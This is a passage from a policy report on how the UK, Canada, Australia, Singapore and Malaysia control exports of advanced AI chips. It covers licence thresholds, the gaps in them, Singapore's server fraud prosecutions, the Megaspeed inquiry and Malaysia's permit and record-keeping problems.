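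All three can also point to an inconsistency in American policy. Tan notes that making Nvidia's H200 requires ASML's EUV machines. The Netherlands has given up selling those machines to China, but Washington now lets Nvidia apply to sell China the chips made with them. The AI Overwatch Act would partly answer this complaint if it became law, because it targets sales of Blackwell-class chips to China.

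Most of this dispute concerns chipmaking equipment, where European companies have billions of euros at stake. Restricting exports of finished AI chips should be easier for Europe, because the chips are American designs and no member state is known to earn much from reselling them to China. A member state with a large port or airport, such as the Netherlands or Germany, could put chips above the American thresholds on its national control list. Others could follow, and the Commission could later add the entry to Annex I if member states made the necessary international commitments. Controls on immersion lithography equipment took a similar route, with a little over two years between the first Dutch licence requirement and the EU-wide one.

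## How closely do the UK, Canada and Australia already match US controls?

The UK comes closest of the three. Since April 2024 it has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to any country. Canada and Australia also extended their export controls in 2024, but Canada's changes mainly covered quantum computers and chipmaking, while Australia's mainly covered who may receive controlled technology and where it goes next. None of the three uses its export law to stop a Chinese-owned company from buying an AI server domestically, as the United States does.

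### The UK's entry for AI chips

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which handles UK export licences, announced the chip controls in *NTE 2024/04* (2024), together with controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced materials. It said the UK and several like-minded countries had committed to the controls. The UK government (2024) held no formal consultation, citing the seriousness of the threat to national security.

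The original entry in the UK government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped a similar test in 2023, after Nvidia slowed the links on some of its chips to get round it. The UK adopted the test some months later, so its entry did not cover one of those chips, the H800. The like-minded countries may have settled their wording before the US changed its own.

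In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) announced a revision aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training". The current entry, 3A501.a.16 in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), has no link-speed test and uses the US formula for TPP. A companion entry, 4A507, covers computers that contain these chips. Together they cover servers with H100s, H200s or Blackwell chips, including the B300 servers that fall far below the threshold in the older Wassenaar entry for computers.

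The UK threshold is still higher than the American one of 4,800, and some well-known chips fall between the two. Multiplying each chip's published speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length gives:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

L40S: 733 × 8 = 5,864

The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, and companies use the L40S mainly to run finished models. Exporting either chip to China requires a US licence, but both fall below the UK's threshold of 6,000. The UK also has no equivalent of the US performance density test, which covers smaller, efficient chips. A British reseller could probably send a server with eight used A100s to Malaysia without a UK licence, because the server also falls below the threshold in the older entry for computers (8 × 0.3 × 19.5 ≈ 47, against a limit of 70).

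The UK entry also contains an arithmetic error. It gives 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits as an example of a TPP of 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the American threshold. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The drafters seem to have copied the American example and changed only the TPP. An exporter of A100s, which perform 312 trillion, could reasonably be confused about whether they need a licence.

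In December 2025 the UK moved these entries from its national list to its main dual-use list. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that this aligned Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where EU dual-use law applies directly. That suggests the EU's November 2025 additions include the same entry for AI chips. If so, newer Nvidia servers also need a licence to leave the EU, though exporters would have to confirm this in the EU text.

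### Where a British exporter can send a server

Exporters can sometimes meet a licence requirement without applying for an individual licence. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), introduced in June 2026, lets any registered exporter send many dual-use goods to the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, among others. It does not cover China or Malaysia, so a controlled AI server going to either needs a separate licence. For Singapore, the exporter must check a further list of excluded goods before relying on the open licence.

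The UK added Singapore after a review of past licensing decisions found that officials had consistently approved such exports and that the exports presented little risk, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. Five months later, BIS named Singapore as a place with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The British review covered many kinds of goods, while BIS was concerned with AI chips, so the two judgements don't strictly contradict each other. But past approvals are a poor guide to diversion if smugglers present officials with a convincing buyer.

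The open licence does have safeguards. Exporters can't use it for deliveries to a customs free zone, or for goods they know will go on to a country outside the list without further processing. They must also keep records for at least four years and accept audits. These conditions would catch a careless reseller more easily than one who has been deceived about where the goods are going.

The UK's catch-all powers cover goods below the list thresholds if they are for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the missiles that carry them, or certain military applications. The military-use power has covered China since 2022, whereas it is doubtful whether the EU's equivalent does. Like most allied catch-alls, the UK's powers would not obviously cover a sale to a commercial buyer.

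The UK has a newer power that would work well against chip smuggling if it covered China more broadly. Since May 2026 the government has been able to require a licence for an export to a third country when it tells the exporter that the goods may be diverted to a sanctioned person or destination (Baker McKenzie, *UK introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls*). Skadden's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) advises exporters to look especially at countries in the government's guidance on evasion of Russia sanctions. The power might cover goods diverted to a Chinese company that the UK has already sanctioned for supplying Russia, but the UK has no general trade sanctions on China. To use the power against AI chip diversion, ministers would have to extend it to goods on the dual-use list.

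### Canada's open border with the United States

For decades, Canada and the United States have let most dual-use goods cross their border without individual licences, an arrangement that grew out of their joint arms production during the Second World War. Each country therefore has a strong interest in what the other allows to be exported to third countries.

Canada's main recent change was the *Order Amending the Export Control List* of 31 May 2024, which added five controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors under a new item, 5506, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters No. 1129*. Since 20 July 2024, exporters have needed an individual permit to send these goods or technologies anywhere except the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *Canada amends Export Control List to include goods and technology* reports.

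The order covers quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. It also refers to gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. In December 2024 the government proposed further controls, warning in the Canada Gazette that equipment for making advanced chips could help others develop better military systems. Another order followed in March 2025.

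It is less clear whether Canada controls finished AI chips as the UK does. GHY's *Canada's Export Control List Guide Available and Updated* lists additions to item 5506 that include cryogenic cooling systems, manufacturing tools and "Advanced CMOS ICs". That last phrase could include Nvidia processors, since CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips. It could also be as narrow as the comparable UK entry, which covers only CMOS chips designed to work at about −269°C, useful in quantum computers. An exporter would need to check the full technical description.

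Older Canadian rules cover some AI chip exports. As a Wassenaar member, Canada controls powerful computers, and a server with eight H100s exceeds the Wassenaar threshold. Canada also controls American-origin goods under item 5400, which is meant to prevent companies from evading US export controls by shipping through Canada. But a general permit has traditionally let exporters send most of these goods to most countries, and an Nvidia server built in Taiwan may not count as American-origin. Canada's catch-all control, item 5505, covers weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, so it would be of little use against a commercial AI developer.

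Canada could close much of the gap by adding an entry like the UK's to item 5506. Doing so would not have to disturb trade with the United States, which item 5506 already exempts.

### Australia's rules on re-export and foreign recipients

Australia changed its defence trade law in 2024 to support AUKUS, its security partnership with the UK and the United States. The three governments wanted to share submarine and other military technology more easily, so each created exemptions for the other two. The Australian Government (2024) predicted that licence-free trade would lower costs and "revolutionise trade" among the partners.

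Since 1 September 2024, companies have been able to move most military and dual-use goods and technology among the three countries without an Australian permit. The University of Newcastle's *Legislative background* explains that they must still notify the authorities before each transfer. If AI servers qualify, these notices could help investigators trace equipment that later disappears. They would not cover a server that an Australian company imports directly from Taiwan, which is a more likely route.

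In return for easier trade with its partners, Australia tightened its export controls for everyone else. The penalties for the new offences applied after a six-month transition, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australian offences for new export controls regime commence 1 March 2025* (2025). The offences cover some re-exports and some transfers inside Australia, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act*. These are two features of American law that most allies lack, although Australia's versions are much narrower.

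The re-export offence can apply when someone abroad passes on controlled goods that were exported from Australia. For dual-use goods, it covers only the more sensitive entries, so it may not cover AI servers. Unlike the US foreign direct product rule, it also does not cover servers that never entered Australia.

Australia's offence for domestic transfers covers technology, meaning controlled technical information. An Australian engineer may need a permit to give controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in Sydney, but a dealer doesn't need one to sell a server to that colleague's company. The University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*, written for its researchers, describes the change as a new offence of supplying listed technology to a "non-exempt foreign person" in Australia.

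Australia's Defence and Strategic Goods List, which follows the international lists, determines whether a finished server needs an export permit. A server with eight H100s should need one under the Wassenaar computer entry. A newer B300 server would need one only if Australia has added something like the UK's AI chip entry. Australia also has catch-all powers over exports for weapons of mass destruction and military uses, and a minister can block an unlisted export whose military use would harm the country's security or international relations.

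### Would a server need a national licence?

The table compares the three countries' own rules with the American ones. American law can apply in all of these cases as well.

| Country | Server sent to China | Server sent to Malaysia | Server sold to a Chinese-owned firm at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, since November 2026 | No export if the server stays in the United States, but a licence is needed for such a firm abroad |
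| UK | Yes for H100 and Blackwell servers, probably not for A100 servers | Same as for China | No |
| Canada | Probably for eight H100s, unclear for newer servers | Same as for China | No |
| Australia | Probably for eight H100s, unclear for newer servers | Same as for China | No, though controlled technical information may need a permit |

The last column shows the largest difference. If a Chinese company's London subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s and keeps them in Slough, the seller needs an American licence but not a British one, because the chips stay in the UK. The UK would need a different power to restrict the sale.

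The UK's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers intervene when a buyer acquires control of a company or sensitive assets. In 2022 they used it to order Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip factory. The law might apply to an unusually large purchase of AI servers, but it is designed to examine individual deals, and officials could not easily use it to vet every customer of a hardware dealer.

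### What these countries can contribute

The UK, Canada and Australia export few AI chips, and a server going from Taiwan to Singapore never passes through their customs. They would contribute most by controlling what their own companies and residents do.

The UK's brokering rules for dual-use goods mostly concern weapons-related uses, so they would probably not stop a London reseller from arranging the sale of servers to China if the servers never enter Britain.

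Data centres will matter more as they expand. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans with partners to install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in the UK, close to the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. A Chinese company could rent some of this capacity, so the UK would have reason to make operators record who their large customers are.

The UK also has chip designers, above all Arm, whose processor designs appear in most smartphones and many data centres. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm had not sold its most powerful server designs to Alibaba because it expected the American and British governments to refuse licences. The UK list now also covers the technology for developing, producing or using computers with advanced AI chips. A British company that sent only unpublished repair instructions to someone running smuggled servers in China might therefore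 need a licence.

### What is known about enforcement

UK law allows up to 10 years in prison for exporting controlled goods without a licence, but most cases end in a financial settlement with the tax and customs authority, as Squire Patton Boggs notes. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Notices to exporters* record several such settlements and the jailing of a director in early 2026 for an illegal export. Strong & Herd's *2025 Export Control Highlights* describes an October 2024 settlement over unlicensed dual-use exports and reports that more companies are disclosing their own breaches.

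These cases show that the UK enforces its export law, but the notices' titles do not mention AI chips. Self-reporting works best with established companies that have made a mistake and want to keep exporting. A trading company set up for one illegal order is unlikely to report itself.

Canada's best-known recent cases have gone to court in the United States. In 2024 a couple from Montreal pleaded guilty in New York to sending electronics to Russia through other countries. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against a Canadian citizen from Ontario, who ran an IT company in Virginia, for allegedly scheming to send Nvidia chips to China. He worked in the United States, so his case provides little evidence about whether chips are smuggled through Canada.

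Australia's new offences have applied only since March 2025, so authorities have had little time to build and try cases under them. The number of notices and permits would be an early sign of whether companies are complying, but it would not cover sales they conceal.

### Obstacles at home

The UK, Canada and Australia sell so few AI chips to China that none of them would lose much by refusing to export them. The worry is that China could retaliate against their other exports. Australia has the most at stake, because China buys about a third of its goods exports, including most of its iron ore. China buys only about 4% of Canada's goods exports, but these include farm products that matter a great deal to the western provinces. Keir Starmer, as British prime minister, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, both went to Beijing in January 2026 to improve trade relations.

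Universities make controls on technology harder to apply than controls on hardware. All three countries depend on international students and researchers, many of them Chinese, and a professor may not realise that an email or a lab meeting can count as an export. Australia exempted fundamental research from its new rules, which limits the burden but leaves universities to decide where fundamental research ends. Canada refuses federal grants for sensitive research with more than 100 named foreign institutions, most of them Chinese. The policy shows that an ally can publish a list of Chinese organisations, though denying a grant is much easier than policing server sales.

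Licensing staff are another limit. In October 2026 the Export Control Joint Unit temporarily paused the service that tells companies whether their products are on the control list. That may reflect a staff shortage or a change of system, but the pause leaves exporters with less help interpreting complicated entries such as the one for AI chips. The new open licence should remove more than 500 individual applications a year and free officials to examine riskier exports, but they will also see fewer transactions before the goods leave.

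Trade tensions with Washington have made it harder to ask the three governments to do more. In 2025 the United States put a 10% tariff on most British and Australian goods, and a 35% tariff on Canadian goods that did not qualify under the North American trade agreement. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so Canada has much to gain from better relations, but its leaders also have to avoid appearing to give in to pressure. Each government could offer cooperation on chips in trade talks, but would find it easier to defend at home as a way to keep smugglers from using its companies.

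## Why does Singapore not enforce US chip controls?

Singapore's government enforces its own export control law and United Nations (UN) Security Council sanctions. It does not enforce "unilateral" controls, which another country imposes by itself, and it considers the American restrictions on AI chips unilateral. A company that sends a restricted server from Singapore to China may therefore break American law without breaking Singaporean law, although the police intervene if someone lied to get the server.

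The government set out this policy in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which says that companies in Singapore should take other countries' controls into account and that the government does not condone evading them "through fraud or dishonest practices". Singapore Customs' *JOINT ADVISORY* (2025) had told traders much the same in April 2025, adding that the policy applied to all the country's trading partners. So the government objects to the deception, and to the use of Singapore's name in it, rather than to China having the chips.

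The reason isn't in either document, but it is fairly easy to guess. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual economic output, and both the United States and China are among its largest partners. If Singapore enforced American controls, China could ask it to enforce Chinese ones too, and it would eventually have to choose between them. In October 2025, for example, China announced that some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths would need its permission, although it suspended the rule a month later.

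Singapore has restricted trade without a UN decision before. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, Singapore banned exports to Russia of military goods and of listed electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. The government could presumably restrict AI servers bound for China in a similar way, so the main obstacle is policy rather than a lack of legal power.

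### Does Singapore's export law cover AI servers?

Singapore's own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers some of what the US controls. The Act has been in force since 2003 and requires exporters to get a permit for anything on its control list. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* explains that the Act also applies to goods passing through the port, electronic transfers of technology, and brokering.

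That list follows international models, not the American one. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the version in force since December 2025 is based on the 2024 editions of the Wassenaar munitions list and the EU's dual-use list. As in the EU, a server with eight H100s should therefore need a permit under the older entry for computers, while one with eight B300s probably doesn't unless Singapore has added an entry of its own. The 2024 edition of the EU list predates the EU's additions of November 2025.

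Goods that only pass through Singapore face looser rules. A server counts as transhipped if it changes ships or planes there under a single set of transport documents and no local company is the consignee. Such cargo needs no permit if it leaves the free trade zone within 45 days of arriving by sea or 21 days of arriving by air, unless it is on a stricter list. If a Singaporean company takes delivery of the same server and then sends it to Malaysia, the shipment is an export and the ordinary permit requirement applies.

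The rules on brokering are narrower still. Companies that arrange sales between two foreign countries must register with customs only if the goods are certain weapons, ammunition or explosives, or are connected with weapons of mass destruction. A Singaporean company that orders AI servers in Taiwan for delivery to Malaysia does not have to register. The Act's catch-all power is also limited to weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, so it would be of little use against a commercial AI developer.

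Exporting listed goods without a permit carries up to two years in prison for a first offence. The fine can reach S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed shipment worth S$100 million could cost the exporter S$300 million. That would deter an established company, but a company with no assets could not pay it. Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, which may be one reason prosecutors have preferred that charge.

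### What does the 22% figure show?

Singapore became a suspect largely because of Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to October 2024 the company billed 22% of its revenue to customers there, more than to any other country except the United States, as Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, recalls. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about $35.1 billion, so the sum was:

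0.22 × $35.1 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

Singapore has nowhere near enough data centres to absorb that much hardware every three months. Its share of Nvidia's annual revenue had roughly doubled since the year to January 2023, in which the American controls began. In a January 2025 letter to the national security adviser, American lawmakers singled out Singapore and urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

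The next month a Singaporean trade minister told parliament that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products it physically delivered to Singapore (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 statistics showing that only about 1% of the chips are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that most of the advanced chips sold on paper to Singapore never enter the country.

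Large companies often have one office handle invoices for a whole region, so it is normal for goods to be billed to one country and delivered to another. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that more than 99% of the data centre revenue it billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. If so, most of the 22% comes from American technology companies buying chips through Singaporean offices for data centres elsewhere. Nvidia has an interest in playing down diversion, but its account fits a market dominated by a few very large buyers.

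Neither the 22% nor the 1% therefore shows whether chips went to China. Even the servers delivered to Singapore can be re-exported. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130.5 billion, so 1% was about $1.3 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that would be enough to buy about 43,000 chips, nearly a third of the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024.

Both figures may also leave out the kind of sale that smugglers use. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and their contractors, and its accounts record where it sent the invoices. When a Singaporean reseller buys a finished server from Dell, the sale appears in Dell's accounts. The servers in Singapore's criminal cases came from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, so they may not be counted in either the 22% or the 1%.

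Billing data would be more useful if it were broken down by customer. In a national total, a $50 million order from a new trading company is hard to see among billions of dollars of orders from well-known companies. With customer-level data, investigators could look for companies with large orders and little history, and compare each invoice with the delivery address and the servers' current location.

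### The server fraud prosecutions

The criminal cases began with an anonymous tip-off about servers going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said in The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) that the tip did not come from a foreign government. The servers had come from the United States and probably contained items under US export controls.

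On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology group. Mothership (2025) reports that they had allegedly promised a supplier that they would not transfer its goods to anyone but the authorised recipient. Li Ming, a Chinese national, had allegedly told a supplier that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

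Within a week, prosecutors added another fraud charge against both Wei and Woon, this time over statements to Super Micro, and a computer misuse charge against the third man (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers that likely contained*). Prosecutors told the court that the case involved US$390 million of transactions (The Edge Malaysia, 2025, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*).

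The case grew little for more than a year. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, and in July they charged three Aperia Group companies and Luxuriate Your Life. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Li allegedly misled Super Micro by saying that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

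The July charges also concerned the proceeds of the alleged fraud. Wei now faces 11 charges, including three of money laundering, and prosecutors say he put more than S$38 million of the proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The police have barred him from selling it. His lawyers said that he and the Aperia companies would contest all the charges, and asked the authorities to take account of "regulatory flux". The American rules did change several times in this period, but the charges are about whether the buyers told suppliers the truth, which doesn't depend on those rules.

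In November 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces one charge for each transaction, and each carries up to 10 years in prison. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the charges are for money laundering. Prosecutors say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were obtained through Aperia's fraud, and that Shi consented to the purchases. They do not say that he lied to Dell or Super Micro.

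If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers contained 7,336, about 5% of the median smuggling estimate for 2024. The $390 million of transactions works out to about $425,000 a server, a plausible price for Nvidia hardware, though the transactions and the server count may not cover the same sales. The police have not said publicly that the servers reached China.

Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and all the cases are pending. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

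### What can fraud law reach?

Prosecuting fraud has advantages for a government that doesn't want to enforce another country's controls. Prosecutors need to prove that a buyer lied about the end user, but not where the server ended up, which is often the hardest fact to establish. They also don't have to track changes in US control thresholds. The money-laundering charges extend the case to companies further down the chain that never spoke to the supplier.

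Prosecuting fraud in Singapore still depends indirectly on American law. Dell and Super Micro ask who will use their servers largely because US rules require them to know, and Singapore's prosecutors can then check whether the buyer's answer was true. If a supplier didn't ask, there might be no lie to prosecute. There is also no obvious fraud when a buyer honestly intends to keep its servers but decides a year later to sell them.

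If someone at a supplier knew where the servers were going, defence lawyers could also argue that the supplier was not deceived. American prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder helped disguise the real buyers of some servers, though their case has not been publicly tied to Aperia's orders.

| Conduct | Fraud law | Strategic Goods (Control) Act |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer in Singapore falsely tells Dell that it will use the servers itself | Yes | Not for the lie itself |
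| A buyer makes no false statement and exports a server with eight H100s | No | Probably needs a permit |
| The same export, but with eight B300s | No | Probably not |
| A Singaporean company openly arranges a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia | No | No, unless it is linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| A data centre openly rents chips to a Chinese company | No | No |

Fraud cases also come late. The alleged lies to suppliers went on for more than a year before the first arrests, and the cases are still open nearly two years later. A permit requirement would at least give customs officers a reason to stop a shipment before it leaves. Facing 20 years in prison and the loss of a house may deter other resellers, but only if prosecutors win.

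The charges might also help with extradition, because lying to an American server maker is a crime in Singapore, while exporting chips that exceed a US threshold is not. Singapore has already extradited a man to the United States over an attempt to buy arms, which had also broken Singapore's strategic goods law.

### Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed

The inquiry that began in February 2025 also covered Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that American prosecutors now link to the Super Micro case. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the police suspected false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

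On 24 June 2025 officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed to check on goods it had received. Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time, was present. The ministry says Singapore had not known of American interest in her or the company before the visit. Police interviewed her the same day and, because she lived outside Singapore, took her passport.

In February 2026 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But the police judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day.

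This looks lenient for someone who had misled a major investigation. The ministry says the police have handled other cases the same way, and a prosecution for misleading them would not have answered the question about the servers. But the decision meant giving up the one senior figure the police could reach. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

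The ministry blames the lack of evidence partly on Washington. The police needed records from Super Micro to compare with what buyers had declared in Singapore, but the company provided only "limited cooperation". Singapore asked American officials for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025. From September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, and it says it has received little in return. Singapore also sought information from other jurisdictions, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026).

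The US government published its own account a few days later, in the Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026). The statement says that the Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, sought sales records from Nvidia in May 2025 and carried out the June visit with Singaporean officers. It does not mention Singapore's requests for help.

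| Point | Singapore's account | The American account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | February 2025, independently of any foreign request | 2024, after monitoring for possible diversion |
| June 2025 visit | A voluntary check, and Singapore's first sign of American interest | An "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean officers |
| Help with evidence | Repeated requests about Super Micro, with little response | No mention |

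The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Washington hasn't denied receiving the requests and Singapore agrees that the visit took place. They suggest that both governments investigated the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing about the American inquiry.

The Justice Department may have had a good reason to withhold evidence, because it was preparing a case against people connected with Super Micro and American law restricts sharing evidence given to a grand jury. It unsealed its first indictment in March 2026, a few weeks after Huang left Singapore. Evidence from the Super Micro case might have changed the decision about her, though prosecutors have not charged her or Megaspeed in that case.

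Both governments published their accounts after press reports linking Huang to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and to Chinese intelligence, so each had a reason to show it had acted firmly. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and Beijing rejects the allegation. The US and Singapore have agreed to keep discussing the case, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

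In this case, the suspects and trading companies were in Singapore, but a key supplier and its records were in the United States. Singapore's police therefore needed evidence from the United States, whereas people usually describe a wider coalition as a way for Washington to get evidence from abroad. An agreement that obliged only Singapore to share information would not have helped the police get that evidence.

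### Facilitated checks and "trusted access"

The day after the United States announced licence requirements for chip shipments to Singapore and four other countries, Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore. He pointed to the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed as a precedent. He thought Singapore could manage the effect on goods passing through, and was more concerned about the chips that its own companies and data centres use.

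That priority makes sense for Singapore's economy but doesn't fit the diversion problem very well. Inspectors can count the roughly 1% used in Singapore's data centres, but they can't find servers that a Singaporean company ordered for delivery to Malaysia. To trace those, BIS would need ownership, payment and freight records, many of which Singapore's authorities can obtain.

On 17 November 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements to facilitate continued trusted* (2026). Tham reports that they also discussed the need for clear and consistent rules for legitimate business. Singapore had joined the US-led Pax Silica partnership in December 2025, but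 membership had not kept it off the list.

The governments have not announced any terms. Singapore could offer regular inspections and quicker access to company records without adopting the American control list, and could ask for faster licences and help with evidence in return. Agreeing to block a sale just because Washington objected would be harder, since Singapore has always declined to enforce unilateral controls of that kind.

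## Can Malaysia control the chips in its data centres?

Malaysia's formal rules are stricter than Singapore's. Since July 2025 companies have needed a Malaysian permit to send powerful American AI chips out of the country, so smuggling them to China can break Malaysian as well as American law. But anyone can bring the same chips in without a permit, so the officials trying to stop them from leaving don't know how many have arrived. Data centres also don't have to tell the government who uses their chips.

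### What the 2025 permit covers

Malaysia's main export control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, has a control list called the Strategic Items List and a catch-all power for goods that aren't on it. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) used the catch-all power for AI chips. Its statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (14 July 2025) required a permit for all such shipments with immediate effect. MITI presented this as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

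The catch-all power was quick to use, but it may be open to challenge. As MITI summarises it, a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the item or use it for a "restricted activity". The Act defines restricted activities mainly as those involving weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. A company sending servers to a Chinese online retailer could argue that it had no such suspicion, even though the ministry's statement covers every export.

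Adding the chips to the list would remove this argument, because the permit requirement would then depend on the chip's capabilities rather than the exporter's suspicions. The ministry could also use the listing to define its terms. The 2025 statement doesn't define "high-performance", whereas the American rules set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP). "US origin" is also ambiguous for a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The ministry clearly had Nvidia's chips in mind, but a defence lawyer could still dispute whether the term covers them.

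Some AI servers may have needed a permit before 2025, because Malaysia's export control list has long followed the EU's. The EU list's older entry for computers covers a server with eight H100s but not one with eight B300s.

*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that giving customs false information about such goods is also a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. This law may be more useful than the permit rule for older shipments, because Malaysia only introduced its permit in July 2025. The alleged lies in Singapore's main server fraud case ended in February 2025. If any of those servers went on from Malaysia to China before July, the exporter may not have needed a permit, but a false customs declaration could still be a crime.

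### Enforcing a permit without a register

On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes his request as "give us a list". The authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

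He needs the list because an inspector can only find missing servers by comparing what is there with what should be:

servers that should be there = servers imported − servers lawfully exported − servers scrapped

Export permit records don't cover smuggled servers, because smugglers don't apply for permits. To tell whether servers are missing, inspectors also need to know how many a company has imported and scrapped. Suppose a company has imported 1,000 servers, obtained permits to export 50 and scrapped none. It should have 950. If inspectors count 700, then 250 are missing and the company needs to explain where they went. Inspectors who knew only about the 50 permits and the 700 servers on site couldn't tell that any were missing.

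Malaysian customs officers presumably have some of the missing information, since importers have to declare their goods. But the international tariff codes for computers don't distinguish a server full of Blackwell chips from an ordinary server, and the importer named on the declaration may be a reseller or a freight company. Someone would have to match the declarations with sellers' records and the equipment in each data centre.

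| What an inspector needs to know | What Malaysian law requires | Who is likely to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Who imported the chips | A customs declaration, but no import permit | The seller, and often the server maker |
| Where the chips are now | No general duty to report this | The data centre and the company that owns the servers |
| Who uses them | No duty on data centres to disclose this | The company renting out the computing power |
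| Which chips have left Malaysia | An export permit, since July 2025 | The exporter and its freight company |

The US government may not have a complete list either. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia without a Chinese parent needed no American licence, so they had no reason to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) their names. Many servers also went directly from factories in Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through American customs. The new US licence requirement will produce records of future shipments, but it won't identify the owners of chips already in Malaysia.

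Nvidia and the server makers should know more. The day before his speech in parliament, Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about the companies buying its chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). But even Nvidia may not know which reseller bought a finished server. Singapore's police also wanted sales records from the United States, but as evidence about particular suspects, whereas Malaysia is asking for basic information that it could require importers to provide.

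### An industry with many Chinese customers

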